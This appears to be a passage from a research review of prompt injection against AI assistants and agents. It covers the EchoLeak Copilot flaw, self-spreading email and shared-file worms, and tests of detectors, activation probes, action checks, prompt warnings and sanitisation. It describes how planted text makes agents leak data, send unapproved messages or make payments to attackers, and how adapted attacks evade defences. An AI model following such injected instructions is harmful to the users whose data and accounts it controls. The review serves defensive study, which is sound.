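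Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, customers had nothing to do, and nobody had exploited it. Aim Labs reports that Microsoft also confirmed no customers were affected. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists no exploitation, but it was made only three days after the disclosure. Neither the advisory nor Aim Labs explains how Microsoft checked. The "real-world" exploit in the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper was thus a demonstration by researchers on a real product, with no known victims.

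The fix changed Copilot but not the emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Any similar email sent before May 2025 could still be in the recipient's mailbox. The repaired Copilot should no longer leak data because of it, but another assistant with access to the same mailbox might.

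Copilot had a similar flaw a year earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that also began with an email and collected sensitive information from the inbox, but needed the user to click on a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery, and EchoLeak took about four months to fix. Such emails could have worked for longer than that, because both flaws existed before anyone reported them. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot, although the description in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) doesn't mention email.

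### What stops an old email from working

Deleting the email removes the danger only if the index drops it too and no other copy remains. In the design Cohen and colleagues studied, the assistant stores whole exchanges, so if the office manager replied to the caterer, the stored exchange would still contain the soup instruction after the manager deleted the original.

A developer can also restrict what the assistant retrieves. Cohen and colleagues suggest storing only mail from known senders, or only messages that the user sent or answered. This would keep most strangers' emails out of the context, but the assistant would miss useful information in them.

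It is unclear whether such a restriction would have stopped EchoLeak. Aim Labs says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. But Ravia, from the same team, writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, as far as the team knows.

An email can also stop working without anyone trying to remove it. If enough newer messages match the user's requests more closely, the email no longer ranks among the *k* texts the assistant retrieves. A new model may ignore an instruction the old one followed, and a new filter may block it.

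Changing the search software can greatly affect how often an assistant retrieves a planted email. Cohen and colleagues tested five programs that convert text into numbers, using the same planted email and mailboxes. When the assistant retrieved 60% of each mailbox, the results included the planted email 57.1% of the time with one program and 19.9% with another.

### The email worm

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a planted email could spread from one mailbox to the next. They built their own email assistant and ran it on real messages from 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. Each mailbox held 100 of the employee's emails and one planted email. The assistant used Gemini 1.5 Flash and did three kinds of task, 1,000 times each: writing an email from a subject line, expanding a short draft, and answering a message.

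The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the planted email and put both private information and the payload into its draft. With 20 emails in the context, it succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant expanded drafts or answered messages, and less often when the assistant started from a subject line. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once every five emails.

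However, 20% is roughly what chance alone would produce, because the assistant retrieved 20 of about 100 emails. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, retrieving 20 would cover only 0.2% of the mail. A planted email on the subject of the request would be retrieved much more often than a random one, but the experiment can't show how much more often in a mailbox of realistic size.

A second experiment tested whether the payload survived repeated copying. The researchers arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and treated each assistant's draft as an email to the next employee. They put the planted email into the context every time, so the results don't depend on the search. The payload and some private information both appeared in more than 90% of drafts up to the eleventh transfer. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context.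 The rate also varied by model. With ten emails in the context, it was about 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at the twentieth transfer. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) summarises a later version of the research, in which each compromised user's assistant compromised 20 more users within one to three days. At the earlier success rate of one in five, that would take about 100 emails, and each success would have to reach a different person whose assistant worked the same way.

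The researchers kept the worm in the laboratory to avoid releasing it, so they never tested it on a commercial assistant. The payload and the private information were visible in the drafts, so a user who read one before sending it could have stopped the spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the experiment as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

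### Spread through shared files

The email worm relied on assistants that automatically indexed incoming mail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested whether an attack could spread between assistants connected only by the files their users exchanged. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings such as customer support, healthcare administration and social events. Each person had an assistant with a private memory and asked it to read, write and edit files over 10 to 20 time steps.

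Each simulation began with one poisoned file. To spread, the attack had to enter the memory of an assistant that read the file, and then get into a new file that assistant wrote later. A second user then had to ask their own assistant to read the new file. All assistants in a group ran on OpenClaw with the same model, and the researchers ran each group twice per model.

In the table, first-generation assistants were compromised by the original file, and second-generation assistants by files that the first generation wrote. An assistant counts as compromised if its memory contains the attacker's goal.

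| Model | Assistants compromised | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

*Results from Share-Borne AI Virus. The last four columns give the share of runs in which the attack reached each generation.*

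Many runs ended while the attack was still spreading, so the table understates how far it could have gone. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the chance *p* that an attack which had reached one generation would reach the next:

share reaching generation *h* = share reaching generation 1 × *p*^(*h* − 1)

They estimated *p* at 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At 0.71, the share of surviving attacks halves every two generations. At 0.98, it would halve about every 34 generations, but this is an extrapolation because no attack got past the eighth generation, even in larger simulations.

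The rates in the table also depend on the attacker keeping an outside service running, which compromised assistants contacted when they wrote files. The service kept the payload from degrading between copies, so a harness that blocked access to it would have stopped this version of the attack.

A version without the service, tested on DeepSeek V4-Flash, reached the first generation in 38% of runs, the second in 30%, the third in 12% and the fourth in 5%. It faded mainly because assistants with the payload in memory often left it out of the files they wrote, 32% of the time in the first generation and about 65% in the next two. Because this test used a different model and less effort went into the attack, the gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of the service alone.

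Most of the attacker's goals were fairly harmless, such as making an assistant believe that its user prefers a certain drink. Goals that threatened security, such as weakening a firewall or leaking data, spread less well. They reached the fourth generation in 8% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% of runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The researchers also had to develop the attacks separately for each model. GPT-OSS-120B took 109 trial runs and less than $2 in model costs, while GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 runs and about $199. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and they didn't try the strongest assistants available. They expect more effort would eventually succeed against Grok 4.6, as it had against Luna, but they didn't test this.

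OpenAI also encountered self-copying injections during adversarial training of its own models, according to a September 2026 OpenAI report cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. OpenAI reported that these injections could spread through email, files and Slack messages, but it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

### Is one poisoned document a lasting threat to many agents?

The best evidence comes from three larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each with 30 people, three poisoned files and up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran each simulation once per model. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi K2.6, and 90–100% with the other two models.

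In one DeepSeek V4-Pro run, a compromised assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly compromised 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to compromise accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Deleting the original poisoned files after step 5 would not have removed this one, because it was not among them.

A file can also remain dangerous after an assistant has resisted it. In another DeepSeek run, the first assistant to read an original poisoned file never adopted the attacker's goal, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants compromised through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the attack from one poisoned file infected no new assistants for 23 steps and then compromised five more. The researchers argue that resetting an assistant's memory won't end an outbreak, because the next infected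 file it reads can compromise it again.

These are some of the most striking cases from 12 runs, and a typical infected file probably does less. Of the compromised assistants, 53% did not pass the attack on, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. How widely people shared a file strongly affected the spread. In the smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that uncompromised assistants read were infected.

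An outbreak grows if each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average. Early in the large simulations, the average was 1.3 to 2.1. The researchers had given each assistant two to six independent files through which an attack could reach it, so that attacks would not die out simply for lack of contact. The average could be below one in a real organisation, where many documents have only one or two readers.

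Even then, the attack might persist by moving between different kinds of agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a theoretical example with two kinds. The attack would die out within either kind alone, but spreading between them raises the overall growth factor to 1.092 per generation, just enough to sustain it. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this is possible.

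The simulations support the claim that one document can threaten many agents, at least when the agents are susceptible and their users keep sharing files. They can't show how many days or months the threat would last, because a time step has no fixed length. The large simulations had about 190 tasks over 60 steps, so 41 steps correspond to roughly 130 tasks. That many tasks might take a busy team a day or a small office several weeks.

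Email lacks even a comparable simulation. Cohen and colleagues used fixed sets of messages, so no new mail arrived to compete with the planted email. Li and colleagues gave agents realistic inboxes and let changes persist between steps, but they measured whether tasks ended safely, not how long an email stayed effective. No published experiment has tracked a planted email in a real mailbox, where new messages arrive every day, users delete old ones, and the provider changes the model and its filters.

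## How are injections detected, and how well?

A detector's results depend heavily on how closely the test resembles its training examples. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a detector called PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another, at the same rate of false alarms. Some injections can't be recognised from their text alone, because the same words would be a proper request if their claims were true.

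### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Most emails and documents contain no injection, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, of which 10 contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It will flag nine or ten of the injections and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails, so roughly one alert in eleven is real.

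If a share *b* of all content is injected, and the detector flags a share *c* of the injected content and a share *f* of the harmless content, then:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With these invented numbers the result is about 9%. If injections were ten times as common, it would be 49%.

One of the few measured rates comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés and found text hidden to influence automated screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those résumés hid only keywords, such as extra skills, with no instruction to the model. Their figures imply that about seven résumés in every 10,000 contained hidden instructions, close to the rate in the invented example.

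A second check on the flagged items can remove most of the false alarms. If the office ran its roughly 110 alerts through another detector with the same error rates, about nine real alerts and one false alarm would remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both react to the same features of the text.

### Rules for hidden or suspicious text

The simplest detectors follow fixed rules. Some check a file's layout and flag text that a person would probably not see. Others flag phrases that are common in known attacks. Both kinds return a yes or no, often with the passage that triggered the rule.

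Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for the recruitment software company hireEZ. One applies layout rules and passes any suspicious excerpts to GPT-5, which judges whether someone hid them deliberately. Only about 2% of résumés needed this second step, so on average a résumé took 1.35 seconds to check and cost a hundredth of a cent. Manual checks suggested that 86% of this detector's alerts were correct. Many of the false alarms came from decorative text or fragments left over from file conversion.

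The other detector gives GPT-5 a picture of each page and the text extracted from the file, and prompts it to identify the words that appear only in the extracted text. About 93% of its alerts were correct, but it took 25 seconds per résumé, cost 134 times as much, and sometimes reported visible text as hidden.

The number of cases the two detectors missed is less certain. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had cleared and found no hidden text. That result is consistent with hidden text in up to about 3% of the cleared résumés, or some 1,800. That would be more than twice as many as the detectors correctly found in the same dataset.

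Rules about wording can catch injections in visible text, which layout rules can't, but only if the attacker uses the expected words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a set of keyword rules on single prompts rather than emails. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks. They flagged none of the ordinary harmless prompts, but they flagged 23% of the harmless prompts chosen because they discussed security or resembled attacks.

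### Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from examples labelled as harmless or injected. It scores each piece of text, and the harness treats the text as an injection if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Liu tested fifteen publicly released detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents that use tools, while BIPIA puts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model and recorded the results. Liu then planted attacks in the same data, repeated the calls, and labelled any output that changed as injected.

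| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

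*Seven of the detectors tested by Liu. The first three columns give the share of attacks caught with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. The last gives the share of AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm at the detector's default threshold.*

Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the τ-bench attacks whose instructions were in its training set and 56% of the rest, so training on an instruction didn't help when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between them and its public training sources. Those sources do include injections in a similar format, planted in documents and tool outputs.

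Format also affects false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An AgentDojo task averages three or four tool outputs, and a single false alarm stops the task, so the detector would have stopped 69% of tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update. However, a detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark predicted its rate on the other fairly well.

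Liu set each 1% threshold using the same harmless data as the test, which favors the detectors. Both agent benchmarks are also simulations, and Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, so the detectors could rank differently on a real mailbox.

Shire and Kim found a similar problem with harmless text about security. They trained a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on data like its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. The same classifier flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, because most of the wrongly flagged prompts got high scores. None of their three classifiers could, at any threshold, keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so 31% is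 not an estimate of the false alarm rate in everyday use, but a security team's mail might look much like them.

### A second language model as scanner

A general-purpose language model can also detect injections. It reads the content, and sometimes the user's request, and reports whether the content contains one. It can often identify the suspicious passage too, so that other software can remove it.

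*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) tested this on AgentDojo. As the scanner, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless tool outputs and missed 0.13% of injected ones. GPT-4o and o4-mini also had both error rates below 1%, while the older GPT-3.5 had rates of 11% and 16%. A model can recognise attacks that it would follow in another role, since GPT-4.1 carried out 55% of the attackers' goals when it was an undefended agent in the same benchmark.

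In the test by Zhang and colleagues, which used 10,000 résumés, the same method caught only seven of the 100 that had hidden text. The scanner looks for instructions, and if the sample was typical, only about ten of the 100 contained any. It may therefore have caught most of the résumés with instructions and missed mainly those with keywords.

The résumé test also shows that a detector with a low false-alarm rate in one test can have a high one in another. DataSentinel, a language model trained to detect injections, wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless tool outputs in the AgentDojo test by Shi and colleagues. It flagged more than 90% of the résumés, and less than 1% of those contained an injection.

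Smaller scanners do less well. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and one tool output at a time. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 54–78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best of the trained classifiers. On BIPIA, one of them caught 61% of the attacks that requested harmful code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user. The planted sentence about soup is of the second kind. Liu asked the scanners about unrequested actions, so a broader question might have caught more of these attacks, probably with more false alarms.

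### Probes on the model's internal activity

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and scores how likely the model is to have just read an injection. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

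Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen injected example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the attacks on assistant memory in *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six models to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

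A probe for one model doesn't automatically work on another. After a simple alignment of the two models' activations, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.48–0.54, which is close to guessing. A more careful alignment raised this to 0.74–0.85.

An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't give a detector's accuracy or its number of false alarms at any particular threshold. A high AUROC can also come from cues other than the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath examined a common test for probes, which compares the moment when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in attacked conversations. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the number of earlier messages and the length of the latest tool output. Without access to the text or the activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. A probe could therefore pass the test by recognising the typical timing and length of an attack.

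They then tested probes on six open models against harmless cases that were harder to tell apart from injections. These included the same point in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the attack.

| Case | Usual training | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
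| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

*Share wrongly flagged at the default threshold, as the median of six models, from Kale and Vishwanath. The training and test tasks came from the same applications.*

The improved probes still flagged a third of harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Such instructions are common in ordinary email. With a stricter threshold, the improved probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probes, though most of that gain came from a different training method rather than the new examples. In applications that were new to the probes, the improved probes caught 82% and the usual probes 80%.

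Pulipaka and colleagues used probes to compare poisoned documents with clean ones, so position in a conversation probably doesn't explain their results. Differences in length or style could still explain them, because the poisoned documents contained extra text that followed one pattern.

### An email detector that follows the stages of an attack

An injected email causes harm only if several things happen in order. The assistant has to retrieve the email, the email has to get past any defences, and the assistant has to call a tool with the recipient and content that the attacker wanted. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a detector around these stages in September. It combines five kinds of signal:

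- a general text classifier for attacks;
- separate classifiers that predict whether an email will pass the defences, trigger a tool call, and get the recipient and content right;
- a classifier for complete success, which some versions leave out because it had so few examples to learn from;
- rules for suspicious wording;
- checks that compare the email with the user's request, for example to see whether the email asks for an action that the user didn't mention.

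A final formula weights these signals and combines them into one risk score. A low threshold is used to select emails for review, and a high one, which the researchers call strict, is for blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it.

The researchers trained the stage classifiers on LLMail-Inject, a set of 461,640 attacks that people submitted to a public challenge against an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded completely. The researchers also used BIPIA, NotInject (a collection of harmless texts that are hard to classify), and four other datasets, including one published by NVIDIA with 1,272 attacks on agents.

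The classifiers did much worse on later attacks than on familiar ones. When Hashmi and colleagues split the challenge data at random, the classifier for tool calls had an F1 of 0.53. When they trained it on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second, F1 fell to 0.08. F1 for complete success fell from 0.17 to zero. A random split puts similar attacks in both the training and the test data, so the resulting scores overstate how well a detector will handle new ones.

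By AUROC, the tool call was slightly easier to predict (0.70) than the recipient, which is a later stage (0.63). Hashmi and colleagues conclude instead that later stages are easier to predict, because F1 for the right recipient was still 0.94 in the second phase. But F1 can be high simply because most of the examples are positive, while AUROC doesn't depend on the share of positive examples.

Training on harmless texts that resemble attacks greatly reduced false alarms. NotInject contains 339 harmless texts with words that often appear in attacks. A text classifier trained without them flagged 65% of those in its test set. After training on some of them, it flagged 0.6% of the rest, and its F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Raising the detection threshold worked much less well. A classifier trained on LLMail-Inject alone caught only 37% of BIPIA's attacks once its threshold was high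 enough to reduce false alarms on NotInject to about 5%.

The false-alarm rate on other harmless text is probably higher than 0.6%, because the training and test examples came from the same small collection. Shire and Kim found that such training nearly eliminated false alarms on specially written prompts like those in the training set, but left most of those on prompts from public collections.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | NVIDIA attacks caught | F1 on BIPIA | F1 on LLMail-Inject |
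|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email detector, for review | 27.7% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| Email detector, strict | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.732 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as scanner | 1.5% | 75.2% | 0.630 | 0.919 |

*Results from Hashmi and colleagues.*

At the strict threshold, the email detector averaged an F1 of 0.41 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.22 for the best of five released classifiers that the researchers tested without further training. But the detector missed almost all of NVIDIA's attacks, and GPT-4.1 mini had a higher average without special training. The detector's advantage is that it runs locally without a language model.

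Most of the detector's measurable benefit came from the comparison with the user's request, not from the stage classifiers that the paper's title refers to. With the comparison but without the classifiers, the average F1 was 0.386. Adding the classifiers raised it to 0.406, a smaller difference than the variation between test runs.

### Warnings in the model's instructions

A developer can also try to prevent an attack without detecting it, by telling the model how to treat outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this defence against their attacks on assistant memory. The first was a simple warning that told the assistant not to save memories in response to outside content. The second was a refined warning, which software had improved by testing it against attacks. The third put markers around outside content, with a reminder not to save memories from it. The fourth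 combined the markers with the simple warning.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Simple warning | 96.8 / 93.2% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 89.4 / 96.6% |
| Refined warning | 0 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% |
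| Markers | 69.6 / 84.0% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% |
| Markers and simple warning | 16.0 / 26.4% | 1.8 / 2.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

*Share of poisoned documents that led to a false memory about conversation, when the model wrote its own memories, from Pulipaka and colleagues. The first figure in each pair is for the original attack and the second for one adapted to the defence.*

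The same defence can work almost perfectly on one model and barely at all on another. Any of the four defences was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Markers worked well for Kimi K2.6 but did little for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The refined warning stopped nearly all the original attacks on Kimi and DeepSeek, but far fewer of the adapted ones. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the adapted attack succeeded against the refined warning at most 7% of the time on every model except Kimi, where the rate was 37.5%. None of the four defences combined the refined warning with markers.

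Neither the simple nor the refined warning interfered much with normal use. The models still saved memories reliably when the user asked them to.

### Checking the action instead of the text

Another kind of detector checks the agent's proposed tool call against the user's request, then allows the call, blocks it or asks for approval. It only has to recognise an action that the user didn't ask for, not the injection itself.

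*AgentVisor* (2026) describes a design in which each proposed tool call must pass three checks. The tool must be permitted and suit the agent's role, the purpose must follow from the user's request, and details such as the recipient must match what the user specified. If the office manager asks the agent to email a summary to the finance team and an injection changes the address, the third check should catch it.

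*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a separate planner that is given only the user's request and the list of available tools. Since the planner isn't given the email or document, an injection there can't influence it. The planner lists the actions the request should need, and the software blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the call's details differ from those the planner listed, a second check tests whether the call still fits the request.

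The tool-call rules that Zhao and colleagues added to OpenClaw are a simpler version, with fixed policies instead of a plan.

However, action checks miss injections that change only the agent's reply, such as the soup sentence or one that makes a summary give the wrong invoice amount, because there is no suspicious tool call to block. A plan made in advance can also be too narrow, because a user may want the agent to act on what it finds in a document.

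### When an injection looks exactly like a real request

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no detector can solve the whole problem. Suppose the removal firm emails the office to say that the head of facilities has approved a second van, and asks it to confirm the booking. The agent should confirm only if the approval is real, but the email would be the same if someone had invented it.

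The argument, published in May 2026, draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the authority under which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these points that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

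A short proof gives the consequence. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can, where the action is right in one and wrong in the other. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability *p*:

share of attacks carried out = *p*

share of legitimate requests refused = 1 − *p*

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other. The proof doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. That depends on what the agent can verify, for example by checking a digital signature, searching company records or asking the user. The researchers predict that these pairs will become more common as agents work more independently, which is plausible.

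They also tested whether existing classifiers could detect false claims of authority. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in only one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 at telling the versions apart and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, both close to guessing. The classifiers are designed to detect the typical language of attacks, which neither version contained, and they had no access to the user's request, so these results don't really show a flaw in them.

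An action check does have access to the user's request, which is enough to decide some of these cases. In half of the tests, the user asked only for a summary or something similar, so any reply was wrong whether or not the claimed authority was real. A planner that never reads the email wouldn't include a reply among the expected actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test such a check, but their results suggest it would help. In these cases, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that didn't, so the false claim added little to the model's tendency to go beyond the user's request.

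In the other half, the user had asked the agent to reply, so replying was appropriate, and the model did so at least 97% of the time. The argument is strongest for open-ended requests like these. If the manager asks the agent to deal with the removal firm's emails, the agent can confirm a van without going beyond the request, and the recipient is correct. Only the invented approval would be wrong, and an action check can't detect that from the request and the proposed call. The check could block every confirmation that relies on what someone else said, but that would block genuine ones too.

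Injections are also harder to detect and resist when attackers adapt them to their target. In the same paper, adaptation raised the success rate of attacks on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.67% to 96.7%.

Clear limits from the user can make some hard cases easy. In another experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a job it was allowed to do and also to send an outsider something nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that they had to approve outside messages, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. An action check could enforce the same limit without relying on the model to follow it.

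## Can injected text be removed?

Software can remove most known injections before an agent reads them, though this sometimes makes the agent worse at its ordinary work. Removing the text after an agent has stored it is less reliable. In *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents that tried to repair a poisoned memory removed the planted content while keeping the legitimate memories in 56% of cases.

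### Cutting out the suspect passage

When a detector only raises an alarm, the only options are to discard the whole document or read it anyway. Pulipaka and colleagues tested scanners that also locate the injection. Each scanner is a language model that reads a document before the assistant does. If it finds planted instructions, it returns the opening and closing phrases of the passage, and other software can cut everything between them. In the moving document, it would mark the soup sentence and leave the rest of page three.

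The best scanner was Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight Google model. Across three collections of documents, it detected at least 99.9% of the injections and located 95.5% to 98.5% of them. It flagged no harmless documents. Weaker models often detected an injection without finding where it began and ended. GPT-OSS-20B detected 94% of the injections in the largest collection but located only 64%.

These scores don't show that the documents would have been safe after the cut. A location counted as correct if both phrases scored above 0.5 for similarity to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cut could leave part of the instruction behind or remove legitimate text. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't measure attack success after cutting, or how well the assistant did its task with the remaining text. The payloads also followed 20 fixed templates, which probably made them easier to find than the refined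 attack in the main experiments.

### Rewriting the whole file

A model can also rewrite a file to remove injected text. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues tested this on skill files in June 2026, in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*. Before the session starts, a language model called the static guardian rewrites each skill without anything it judges to be an injection, and the agent works from the new version. A dynamic guardian does the same during the session, each time the agent asks for a skill file. The test had 139 combinations of a task and an injection, and each guardian ran on the same model as the agent it protected.

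| Model | Attacks, no guardian | Attacks, static | Attacks, dynamic | Tasks, no guardian | Tasks, static | Tasks, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded and share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, from Fujinuma and colleagues.*

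Warnings in the agent's instructions helped much less. With Sonnet 4.5, 23.0% of attacks succeeded even when the warning named the exact action to avoid, which a real defender couldn't know in advance.

The changes in task success are small and could be partly chance, since only 100 of the combinations counted towards that measure. The damage to the files is clearer. The static guardian deleted all 150 supporting documents and merged their content into the main skill files, which nearly doubled in length on average. The skill for making presentations lost about half its content.

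Rewriting was also less reliable when the attacks changed. The researchers took 43 combinations that were especially vulnerable to reworded attacks and counted each as compromised if any version of the attack worked. Including the reworded versions raised the number compromised from 24 to 35 without a guardian, from 4 to 17 with the static guardian, and from 4 to 8 with the dynamic one. The dynamic guardian resisted the reworded attacks better than the static one, but it reduced task success more. With the original attacks on these combinations, task success was 58.1% without a guardian, 51.2% with the static one and 39.5% with the dynamic one.

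### Replacing text by fixed rules

An injection may influence a model that reads it in order to remove it. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) avoids this by using fixed rules to clean the text. The rules match text that imitates a message from the user or the system, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The software replaces matching text with a placeholder before the agent reads it, and records what it removed.

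A second part of the system checks where each action would send something. The recipient or account must appear in the user's request or in a structured field, such as an email's sender, with a few exceptions for destinations that the user described indirectly. If the check refuses an action, a local language model can reconsider it unless the destination was in the removed text. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the system didn't remove text, but with removal the transfer stayed blocked because the account was in the removed text.

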